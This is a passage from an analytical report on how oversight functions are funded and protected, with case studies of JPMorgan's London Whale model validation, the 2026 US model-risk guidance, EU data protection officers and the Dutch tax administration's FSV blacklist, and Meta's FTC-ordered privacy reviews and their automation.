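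The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because the investment office was pressing for approval. It thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws they had seen.

By the standards of the 2011 guidance, the reviewers were competent enough to spot the model's main weakness and independent enough of the traders to write it down. They could have withheld approval, but they approved the model with a condthat nobody enforced. This may be the easiest mistake for a validation team to make, because it lets everyone feel that the objection has been dealt with.

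More money would have helped with some of this. A second developer or an automated system might well have prevented the error, and a reviewer with time to run both models side by side for a few weeks would have had to ask why VaR had halved. JPMorgan could have paid for these. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports record net earnings of $21.3 billion for 2012. But a larger budget would not have removed the pressure to approve, so the case only partly supports Atkinson's concern about underfunded checking.

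The bank's outside supervisor, the OCC, did no better. According to the Senate investigators, it had received reports showing that the investment office was breaching its limits but did not follow them up.

The VaR model was a conventional statistical model, not AI, but its review failed for reasons that had little to do with the mathematics and can also arise with a machine-learning model: the people who wanted the result built the model, the reviewers had a deadline, and staff ran a version that differed from the one on paper. Errors could easily be harder to find in a neural network. Anyone who had opened the right cell could have seen that the VaR formula divided by a sum, whereas a neural network has millions or billions of learned numbers and no single line to read. Validators of AI therefore have to rely more on testing the results, which JPMorgan's reviewers cut short.

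### Repairs, and what the loss did to trust

After the loss, JPMorgan's board approved changes, several of which concerned the standing of the risk staff more than their methods. The board's risk committee would have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer and be consulted on pay, so the officer would no longer depend only on the chief executive. Managers would report to the committee more systematically on significant model risks, model approvals, and whether staffing and technology were adequate. Internal audit would hire people with risk expertise and examine the risk function more often. The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's 2012 pay to $11.5 million.

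These are sensible arrangements for who pays for an office, whom it reports to and who can remove its head. But the filing describes what the board intended and includes no test of whether the next rushed model would face more resistance.

Nobody seems to have measured trust in JPMorgan's risk controls before and after the loss. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012), a financial press commentary, suggests why investors might have been angry. On 13 April, the bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the investment office without mentioning that it had changed the model. Dimon disclosed the change on 10 May, in the call that revealed the trading loss, and the bank restated the figure as $129 million using the old model. The commentator objected to the bank's failure to mention the change in April at least as much as to the faulty number.

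JPMorgan's shares fell by about 9% the next day. The drop is a poor measure of trust, because investors had also just learned that the bank had lost $2 billion and might lose more. If their trust did fall, possible reasons include the validators' mistake and the bank's failure to mention the new model.

### Do stronger risk functions reduce risk?

One failure at one bank can't show whether strong oversight generally works. Ellul and Yerramilli studied this across just over 70 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), which the Journal of Finance published in 2013.

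The Risk Management Index measures how strong and independent each bank's risk function was, using facts from public filings. It covers whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The idea is that a bank that pays its risk officer nearly as much as its chief executive probably listens to that officer. The index also includes whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with banking experience and how often the committee met.

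They then compared the index with tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the full period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets in the next, other things being equal.

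This is much better evidence than the German survey that Schuett found, because it uses share prices and bad loans rather than managers' perceptions. But it doesn't prove that strong risk functions caused the lower risk. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, as it would have done without the officer. Using the previous year's index makes it less likely that a bank's risk shaped its oversight, but it can't rule out a common cause. The index, which measures rank, pay and experience, also leaves out the risk function's staffing and budget.

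The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the crisis, allowed a stricter test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had these and others had to create them. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three co-authors compared the two groups before and after the change, using data from 2005 to 2018 (summarised in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, but too few banks were close to $50 billion to do the same for chief risk officers.

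They found no significant effect on risk. Of 120 versions of the analysis, which used five measures of risk, 3% showed significantly lower risk under the required oversight, 14% showed significantly higher risk, and the rest showed no significant difference. The 3% is about what one would expect from chance alone. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the versions overlap too much to safely conclude that the law made banks riskier.

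The two studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a bank gave its risk officer, while the Dodd-Frank study measured what happened when the law made banks create the position. An earlier working paper on the law, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, raises the possibility that banks complied but treated the requirement as a nuisance. Ellul and Yerramilli had also considered that risk managers might have no effect because banks appoint them without intending to follow their guidance. Alternatively, the correlation Ellul and Yerramilli found may have come from banks that were already cautious, and their risk officers may have changed little.

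I can't choose between these explanations on the current evidence. Either way, a legal duty to appoint an overseer seems to achieve little by itself, which is consistent with what happened to Homeland Security's civil rights office.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, the three parts of validation and effective challenge. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Incentives are no longer among these requirements, but the agencies mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators elsewhere.

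The largest change is that supervisors will apply less pressure. Under the new text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor handling of models leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They want each bank to fit its checks to its own risks, which is reasonable because a small bank with a few simple models gains little from an elaborate annual review. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn colleagues that examiners will object merely because the bank departed from the guidance.

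The London Whale case suggests that two parts of the agencies' guidance could leave gaps. The agencies say validation should generally come before a model's first use, but they accept that "an urgent business need" may justify using it earlier if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. The traders in JPMorgan's investment office would surely have claimed such a need. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, of the kind found in spreadsheets, from their definition of a model. A VaR model would still count because it rests on statistical theory, but a bank that treated its spreadsheets as mere arithmetic could miss the sort of error that JPMorgan made.

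The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised. The example of JPMorgan's separate review group is good evidence for this. But outsiders can verify a bank's structure more easily than the rigour of its reviews, and a bank can describe almost any review as rigorous.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to rely on their general risk management and governance. The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that scores credit card applications but not to a generative chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the agencies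 planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

A practical reason for the exclusion is that outcomes analysis works well when a model gives a number that can later be checked against the actual result. A chatbot might give thousands of different answers to a question about overdraft fees, and validators first have to decide which count as wrong. This makes independent testing harder, but no less necessary. A bank may still choose to apply the same principles to its chatbots, and its validators will then need senior managers' support because they can't point to this guidance.

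### How banks govern AI now

The most useful supervisory survey on this is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024), which covered 118 firms, including banks, insurers and asset managers. Three-quarters already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of the uses the firms reported. That share is probably out of date, because businesses have taken up generative AI quickly since then.

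Governance was good on paper, with somebody accountable for the approach to AI in 84% of firms. Understanding was weaker. Only 34% of firms claimed to understand the AI they used completely, while 46% reported a partial understanding. Firms were reporting on themselves to their own regulators, so the true picture may be worse.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore looked more directly at validation in its 2024 review of a group of banks. It reported that banks generally required AI systems they considered riskier to be independently validated before launch, and often relied on review by colleagues for the rest. This leaves validators more time for the riskier systems, but it makes the initial risk rating very important, much like the "high-impact" label at Homeland Security. A team that wants to avoid full validation has a reason to argue for a low rating.

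This evidence does not show how many people validate AI at banks or how much banks spend on them, and such figures seem to be lacking. We therefore cannot tell whether validation teams have grown as fast as the AI they check.

Outside suppliers make the validators' job harder still. In the British survey, a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022, and the regulators linked firms' partial understanding to this reliance. US regulators acknowledge in their 2026 guidance that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to validate the vendor models the guidance covers. Validators can test such a model from the outside and refuse it if the results are poor, but they can check how the vendor built it only if the bank negotiated that access before signing the contract.

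## European data protection officers: resources and independence required by law

US bank regulators can expect a bank to give its validators staff and independence, but only through guidance. The European Union requires both by law for data protection officers (DPOs). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, makes many organisations appoint a DPO to advise them on personal data and monitor whether they follow the rules. Employers must fund their DPOs and may not tell them what to conclude, but they can reject their advice. The Dutch tax administration did not ask its DPO for advice for more than a year while it ran a secret fraud blacklist.

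### What Articles 37 to 39 require

Article 37 requires every public authority to have a DPO, except courts doing judicial work. A company needs one if its core business involves regularly and systematically monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. A hospital or an online advertising network would need one. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor. National law can extend the duty to more companies, as Germany's does.

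Articles 38 and 39 set out the DPO's position and tasks. They answer all five of the questions that apply to any oversight office.

| Question | Answer in the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Who pays, and how much? | The employer, which must provide the "resources necessary" for the DPO's tasks and expertise |
| To whom does the DPO report? | Directly to the highest level of management |
| What may the DPO see? | Personal data and the operations that use them |
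| What may the DPO stop? | Nothing |
| Who can remove the DPO? | The employer, but not for performing the DPO's tasks |

The employer must also involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data, and may not give instructions on how to do the job. Legally, this is a stronger position than the privacy officers at Homeland Security had. But the law does not define "resources necessary" in staff, hours or euros. The employer first decides what is necessary, and a regulator may disagree years later. The law behind Homeland Security's civil rights office has a similar gap.

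Under Article 39, the DPO informs and advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, and serves as the regulator's contact. The DPO also advises on data protection impact assessments "where requested". Article 35 requires the organisation to ask for this advice whenever it carries out an assessment, but a DPO who doesn't know about an assessment can't object to being left out.

A manager who disagrees with the DPO can go ahead with a project. Guidelines from Europe's privacy regulators recommend that the organisation write down its reasons. If an assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the processing. But the regulator often depends on the organisation's own assessment to learn of the risk.

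### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a country may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does. A German company had given its DPO notice during a reorganisation. German law lets an employer dismiss a DPO only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the DPO's work.

The court allowed national laws to protect DPOs, within limits. As the law firm Wiggin explains, this protection must not undermine the GDPR's aims, for example by keeping in post a DPO who is no longer qualified or no longer does the job.

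The ruling helps German DPOs, but it also shows that the European protection is narrow. The GDPR forbids dismissing a DPO for performing the DPO's tasks but does not cover most other reasons for dismissal. In a country without a law like Germany's, an employer could abolish the post in a reorganisation, and the DPO would have to persuade a court that the real reason was unwelcome advice.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU considered a company's removal of a DPO who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The court held that a DPO has a conflict of interest if another job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. According to the law firm Hunton, courts must assess this case by case, considering factors such as the organisation's structure. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the two jobs were incompatible in this case.

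The same test would probably rule out a DPO who also ran the IT department and chose which data a model learned from.

### What DPOs told their regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy regulators coordinate, checked in 2023 whether data protection officers (DPOs) had the resources and independence the law requires. Twenty-five regulators sent questionnaires to public bodies and companies and received more than 17,000 replies. Some regulators treated the exercise as fact-finding and others as a formal investigation. The Board published the results in January 2024.

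Most DPOs reported that they had clear tasks, received regular training and were given no instructions about how to do their job. Most also said that their organisation usually consulted them and largely followed their opinions.

The regulators still listed many problems. Some organisations had no DPO although the law required one. Some DPOs lacked money or staff, or had too little time because they also did another job. Others had too little expertise or training. Some rarely or never reported to top management, although Article 38 provides for them to do so directly.

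The answers probably overstate compliance, because organisations and DPOs were describing their own compliance to the authority that can fine them. In one of the national reports appended to EDPB (2024), all the answers came from employers and none from DPOs, and employers are poor judges of whether they give their DPOs enough money. The finding that organisations largely follow DPOs' opinions is also hard to interpret, since DPOs may learn not to offer advice they expect managers to reject.

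Employers have little reason to worry about fines for not involving the DPO enough. Compact (2023), a Dutch magazine on IT auditing, published a breakdown of about €2.4 billion in GDPR fines by type of breach. Fines for this breach came to €875,600, or 0.04% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a fine for several breaches can be counted under another category.

### The Dutch fraud blacklist

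From November 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which then also paid out benefits for rent, health care and childcare, kept a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. FSV was a list and contained no AI, but some of its entries, known as signals, came from the tax administration's own fraud-detection algorithms. Others came from anonymous tips, the police and other agencies. Staff looked people up in FSV when assessing tax returns and benefit claims, and also used it to build risk models.

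Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy regulator, describes the scale of FSV in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), its decision to fine the finance minister. FSV held more than 540,000 signals about more than 270,000 people, hundreds of them children. Some records contained medical details or criminal convictions. Staff sometimes labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation, and they often did not record it when an investigation cleared somebody.

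If people were on the list, the tax administration might correct their tax returns upwards or refuse them a benefit after closer checks. It automatically rejected their requests for a personal payment plan or debt settlement. Few could object, because the tax administration did not tell them about the list, even when they asked to see their data.

The regulator also describes internal documents about risk selection more broadly that used foreign nationality as a reason for further checks. Other supposed warning signs were gifts to mosques and high medical deductions claimed by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić".

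### When the DPO found out

The DPO worked for the Ministry of Finance, which includes the tax administration. The dates below come mainly from the investigation report by the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | FSV goes into use. An employee who managed it later says that nobody with knowledge of privacy law helped to develop it |
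| April 2018 | A quick privacy check finds problems with security, purpose and how long staff keep data |
| 6 November 2018 | Staff begin a data protection impact assessment |
| 21 January 2019 | The first version concludes that the tax administration should replace FSV |
| 26 November 2019 | Managers of the small-business directorate adopt an updated version and order a replacement |
| Early February 2020 | Journalists ask the ministry about FSV |
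| 20 February 2020 | The DPO sees the assessment for the first time |
| 26 February 2020 | Staff urgently ask for the DPO's advice, and he tells them the same day to stop using the data |
| 27 February 2020 | The tax administration switches FSV off |

So the DPO gave his advice 13 months after the assessment was finished, and only because the press had called. The two state secretaries for finance, who were the ministers responsible, said in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that they first heard of FSV on 18 February 2020.

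The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister €3.7 million in April 2022, including €450,000 (about 12%) for failing to get the DPO's advice during the assessment. The regulator called it "zeer nalatig" (very negligent) to have waited until the media asked. The rest of the fine was for lacking a legal basis, stating vague purposes, holding inaccurate data, keeping data too long and securing it poorly. The publicity probably hurt more than the fine, which moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another.

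### Would earlier advice have helped?

According to the regulator, a DPO consulted on time could have warned the tax administration sooner. At best, FSV would then have been shut down about 16 months earlier, in November 2018, when the assessment began. By that date FSV had already run for five years, mostly before the GDPR applied.

Managers might not have listened. The first version of the assessment, which found that FSV broke privacy law, went to the small-business directorate's data coordinator in January 2019. The directorate's managers adopted the updated version only in November, and even then they ordered a replacement without switching FSV off. As an interim measure, the tax administration tried in May 2019 to cut the number of staff with access by changing the internal link to FSV. It also planned to restrict the function that copied signals into Excel files, but had not done so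 when the system went offline. A state secretary later wrote to the Tweede Kamer that the 2019 findings should already have led to a shutdown.

The assessment's findings took more than a year to reach the state secretaries, who did not know that FSV existed. The DPO, unlike the people who wrote the assessment, could have taken the findings straight to the ministry's leadership, and that might have been enough to stop FSV. When he did advise stopping it, the tax administration did so within a day, but journalists were about to publish, so the decision can't be credited to his advice alone.

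### The risk model for childcare benefits

The benefits branch of the tax administration used a different system to choose which claims to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), an earlier fine decision, describes it as a self-learning algorithm in use since 2013. The algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children in a family, to estimate the risk that a claim contained an error. Staff then reviewed the riskiest claims by hand.

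From March 2016 to October 2018, the model for childcare benefit used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators. Combined with other indicators, not being Dutch made a manual check more likely. The minister explained that the indicator was included because of what staff had found in earlier checks, a common way for past suspicion to enter a model. The regulator ruled that the indicator was discriminatory because nothing objectively justified it, and unnecessary because a less intrusive method would have worked.

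The €2.75 million fine, imposed in November 2021, also covered keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and using nationality to look for organised fraud. None of it was for failing to consult the DPO. The GDPR's duty to consult applied only during the indicator's last five months, too late to have much effect.

In the wider childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large sums over small mistakes, and some lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The model that selected claims for review was only one of the causes. Officials demanded repayment under a very harsh reading of the law, which a better model would not have changed.

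FSV and the risk model also show that people can trust an organisation for years when it doesn't deserve it. Hardly anyone on the blacklist knew about it before 2020, so for six years it could not affect their trust. By early 2022 the tax administration had written to about 200,000 people to say they had been on the blacklist, but had told only about half of them why. No survey seems to separate the effect of either system on trust from the effect of the scandal as a whole.

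### The tax administration's privacy staff in 2026

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, placed the tax administration under closer supervision in April 2024. It sent a letter that December, *Opdracht ter verbetering van de privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2024), telling the tax administration to improve its privacy organisation, meaning all the staff with privacy duties. The regulator then interviewed 32 people to see what had changed and reported the results in *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

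By then the tax administration had organised its privacy work in three lines, with directors and their privacy advisers in the first, the chief privacy officer in the second, and the DPO and internal audit in the third. Placing the DPO in the third line stresses independence, but the fit is awkward because a DPO, unlike an internal auditor, must also advise on the decisions being checked.

The regulator found that staff could find the privacy experts more easily and worked together better, and that there were now binding rules for impact assessments. But almost everyone it interviewed found it confusing that the first two lines were split into parallel chains, one for managing privacy work and one for legal questions. Nobody was sure who settled disagreements about what the GDPR meant. Legal experts kept their own archives because the tax administration had no central collection of past advice,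 and the regulator was told there was no time or money to build one.

Privacy coordinators and the chief privacy officer's staff also often had so much to do that they did some tasks badly or not at all. One cause was that leadership had ordered all the required impact assessments to be completed by the end of 2025, which staff felt took no account of how many people were available. Another was that the regulator was supervising more closely. Some directors wanted more staff, while others thought clearer roles would reduce the work enough. If the second group is right, some of a larger budget would go to work caused by unclear roles.

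The DPO still could not tell whether the tax administration was consulting the DPO properly and in time, six years after FSV and four years after the administration was fined €450,000 for failing to do so. The regulator has given it until 1 June 2027 to solve the problems.

### What DPOs do about AI

The GDPR gives DPOs no special task for AI, but most AI that makes or shapes decisions about people uses personal data. Organisations must carry out an impact assessment before they use automated processing to systematically evaluate people and make decisions that seriously affect them. A DPO should therefore see a hiring tool or a benefits model before its launch, and can ask whether the model needs every piece of data it uses. Asking this about the childcare model would have drawn attention to the nationality indicator.

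Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a DPO also has to find out whether the person who supposedly makes a decision really makes it or just confirms the computer's output. This is still unsettled at the Dutch tax administration. In August 2025 the regulator asked it for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's internal briefing *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

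The IAPP survey showed that many employers also give their privacy staff wider duties in AI governance. The EU's AI Act does not require companies to appoint an AI officer, which makes the DPO a convenient choice. But safety, accuracy and security go beyond data protection, and a DPO trained in privacy law may not be able to judge them. Under the *X-FAB* test, a DPO should also be able to review AI systems or keep a list of them, but one who decides which systems the company will use, and with what data, probably has a conflict of interest.

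The European Commission's proposals to simplify the GDPR would leave Articles 37 to 39 unchanged, but could still affect DPOs. In May 2025 it proposed to exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their processing, unless the processing is high-risk. DPOs often learn that a system exists from these records. In November it proposed replacing the national lists of processing that needs an impact assessment with a single EU list. Managers have to ask for the DPO's advice when they carry out an assessment, so they would have to ask less often if the EU list left out processing that the national lists include.

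### Funding an office that cannot stop anything

The FSV case is weak evidence that the DPO needed a veto, because nobody brought the system to him for a decision. A right to block launches would not have helped, because FSV was already in use, having started in 2013. He would have needed to know about the system and have the power to halt it.

Under Article 39, DPOs must monitor compliance, and they don't have to wait for managers to come to them. With enough money for staff to go through the tax administration's applications one by one, the DPO might have found a database of half a million signals himself. The regulator's published decisions don't give the size of his staff or budget, so it's unclear whether he lacked the means or didn't look.

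A good argument against giving DPOs a veto over systems is that managers could treat the approval as the end of their own responsibility, and DPOs would later have to monitor decisions they had helped to make. A milder rule would require managers who reject the DPO's advice to explain why in writing to the head of the organisation, with a copy to the regulator. Management would still make the decision, but the advice would be harder to hide.

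The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has stopped a bad system at the tax administration at least once, when it banned the use of citizens' personal identification numbers in VAT numbers from January 2020. But a regulator works from outside and has many organisations to watch. The authority received a tip about nationality data in childcare benefits in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020, after the benefits branch had stopped using the nationality indicator in its risk model.

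## Meta: a privacy programme ordered by a regulator

Facebook built its present privacy programme under a July 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and to reorganise its privacy work in ways the agency specified. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reports spending more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. Few oversight functions have had both so much money and such a detailed mandate. Since 2025, Meta has been automating much of the checking.

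### What the order requires

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and pay for outside assessments. Neither the programme nor the assessments prevented Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, from obtaining the data of as many as 87 million users. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data and by failing to run an adequate privacy programme.

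The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets new, much more specific terms. A committee of independent directors must oversee privacy and meet at least four times a year. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove one of these directors for doing that job in good faith. The FTC (2019) majority pointed out that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls less than two-thirds of the vote.

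Management chooses the compliance officers who run the programme, but the committee must approve them, and nobody can remove them without the committee's majority vote. This protection is wider than a European DPO's because it applies whatever the reason for removal. However, it covers only the officers' posts, and the order sets no minimum for their staff or budget.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. The FTC says they face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. But the order lets Zuckerberg rely on his own knowledge, on certifications from his staff and on summaries of the reviews and incidents. He could therefore honestly certify a programme with a serious fault if nobody had told him about the fault.

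Meta must also hire an outside assessor, whom both the board committee and the FTC must approve. The assessor reports after the first six months and then every two years for 20 years, and may not base findings mainly on what managers say. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without management present.

Two FTC commissioners dissented. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement left alone the financial incentives that had led to the violations.

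### How a new feature goes through review

Meta must review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch. This would include, for example, an Instagram AI feature that scans the photos on a user's phone and suggests which ones to post.

The developers describe the feature, and a group of privacy specialists, lawyers and others examines it. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which describes the process as of around 2024, lists what the reviewers look for. They would ask whether the feature needs every photo, how long Meta keeps the results, and whether users understand what they are agreeing to. They might want the phone to do the analysis so that private photos never reach Meta's servers.

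They can approve the feature, approve it on conditions or reject it. Since this feature would collect a new kind of data, the order also requires a written statement of the risks and safeguards, including any known safeguards that Meta decided against and why. If the developers refuse to keep the analysis on the phone, their reasons go into a quarterly report to Zuckerberg and the assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. This comes close to making managers explain in writing why they rejected a privacy officer's advice, which the GDPR does not require.

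Before launch, Meta also checks that the code does what the developers agreed to. JPMorgan's reviewers had no such step for the London Whale model. They approved it on a condition, and nobody followed up to check that the condition was met.

If the reviewers and developers can't agree on a feature, the dispute goes to senior product and policy managers and finally to Zuckerberg. The reviewers can delay the feature and record their objection, but they can't stop it if he wants it. The order requires Meta to control the risks it identifies, but Meta itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough for the feature to launch.

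### What the spending figures show

Meta's product, engineering and operations staff working mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023, according to an earlier edition of its *Privacy progress update*. Meta (2025) put the programme's total cost since 2019 at $8 billion. That is roughly $1.5 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026) gives as $201 billion.

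These are large sums for an oversight function, but not all of the money pays for oversight. Some of it pays for technology that engineers build into products, and some of the 3,000 people work inside product groups, which makes them first-line staff. The figures don't show how many people can object to a launch or how much of the money is spent on checking AI, so they can't confirm or rule out an investment asymmetry.

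Meta also reported about 1,400 reviews a month around 2024, or nearly 70 every working day. That count doesn't measure how many features the reviewers changed, delayed or rejected.

There is better evidence of what happened when Facebook spent too little. After the Cambridge Analytica affair became public in 2018, the company promised a comprehensive investigation of apps with past access to user data. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, found in October 2026 that this investigation had been "willfully ineffective". The causes he gave included pressure from senior leaders to keep costs down, poor investigative methods and weak enforcement. He set the company's penalty at $25 billion, far below the $220 billion initially awarded. Meta plans to appeal, and its chief legal officer called the lawsuit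 an attempt to tax speech.

The ruling supports the first part of Atkinson's argument, that underfunding a check can make it fail. But Mathew also found that Facebook kept making public promises after its own staff had concluded that it could not keep them. More investigators would not have fixed that. Users had no way to check the promises, so they could keep trusting the company after it had stopped being trustworthy. No published survey seems to isolate the privacy programme's effect on users' trust since then.

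### The 2023 allegations

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order. Its main evidence came from the first report by the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. Protiviti found that the main foundations of a programme were in place, but that gaps remained which called for "substantial additional work" and more investment. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones put the public at substantial risk. The agency redacted nearly all the details, so outsiders can't tell how bad the problems were, only that they involved areas such as risk assessment, outside apps and staff training.

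The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users about two products. Facebook had promised in 2018 to stop sending people's data to apps they had not used for 90 days, but in some cases it kept sending the data until June 2020. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, let some children chat or join video calls with people their parents had not approved.

The agency proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of under-18s. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* that this would make the assessor "master of all new launches". The objection is a good one, because a gap in staff training could hold up an unrelated product, and an assessor with that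 much power over Meta's income would come under heavy pressure to find no gaps.

Meta called the proposal a "political stunt", as JD Supra (2023) reported, and complained that the FTC was leaving its Chinese-owned rival TikTok alone. It had welcomed Protiviti's report two years earlier. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Meta agreed with the areas Protiviti had picked out and described the recommendations as normal for an early-stage programme. In its formal reply to the FTC, Meta stressed that it had disclosed the coding errors itself.

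Meta's argument about timing is fairly strong. Protiviti judged the programme's first six months, and Meta had fixed the Messenger Kids errors by July 2019, before the programme existed. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal, raised the same point about Messenger Kids, according to Courthouse News. The errors are therefore weak evidence of whether the new reviews worked. Protiviti's findings are more relevant, but they are more than five years old.

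The case has since centred on whether the FTC may change the order. At a hearing before the commissioners, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had agreed to later changes in the 2012 order but not in the 2020 one (FTC, 2024). The FTC decided that it had the authority. Mehrotra (2024) reported that District Judge Timothy Kelly at first declined to intervene, and that in March 2024 an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued constitutional objections. In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's challenge, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

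In April 2026 the government was still opposing Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that by November 2026 the dispute was back before a federal judge in Washington, where Meta's lawyer argued that only the judge's court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement. The restrictions have not taken effect more than three years after the FTC proposed them.

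### Replacing reviewers with software

In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and software assesses the risks from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. An employee told NPR that the change had begun that April.

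Meta's main reasons for automating were speed and consistency. It told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would still use people for new and complex questions. It also kept a separate process for products in the EU. But according to OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and misinformation.

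In NPR's report, quoted by EMARKETER, a former executive warned that launching more products with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. An employee who had worked with the risk team called the change "fairly irresponsible", according to Madhyamam's *Meta may replace human risk reviewers with AI for faster product rollouts*. Both were anonymous, and employees may also have been worried about their jobs. Meta did cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, and Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, told staff that it needed fewer people because of automation.

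Sherman, a Meta executive, disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. A later edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, which describes events in 2025, helps explain what he meant. Meta's experts write reusable requirements, such as a deadline for deleting data when a user asks, and the review system applies them to each product. If a product raises a question that no requirement covers, as some AI products do, senior experts decide it and turn their decision into a new requirement.

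So people write the rules and software applies them. But if the software also chooses which rules fit a product, it is in practice making decisions about risk. For example, if it files the photo feature under an existing rule for photo editing, no expert will consider whether scanning private photos should be treated differently.

The later edition reports 1,800 reviews a month, up from 1,400, but the numbers may not be comparable because it now counts privacy as one part of a broader "risk review". It opens by stating that Meta has "invested significantly" in privacy, whereas the previous edition gave the $8 billion and the 3,000 staff, so outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the programme is growing or shrinking.

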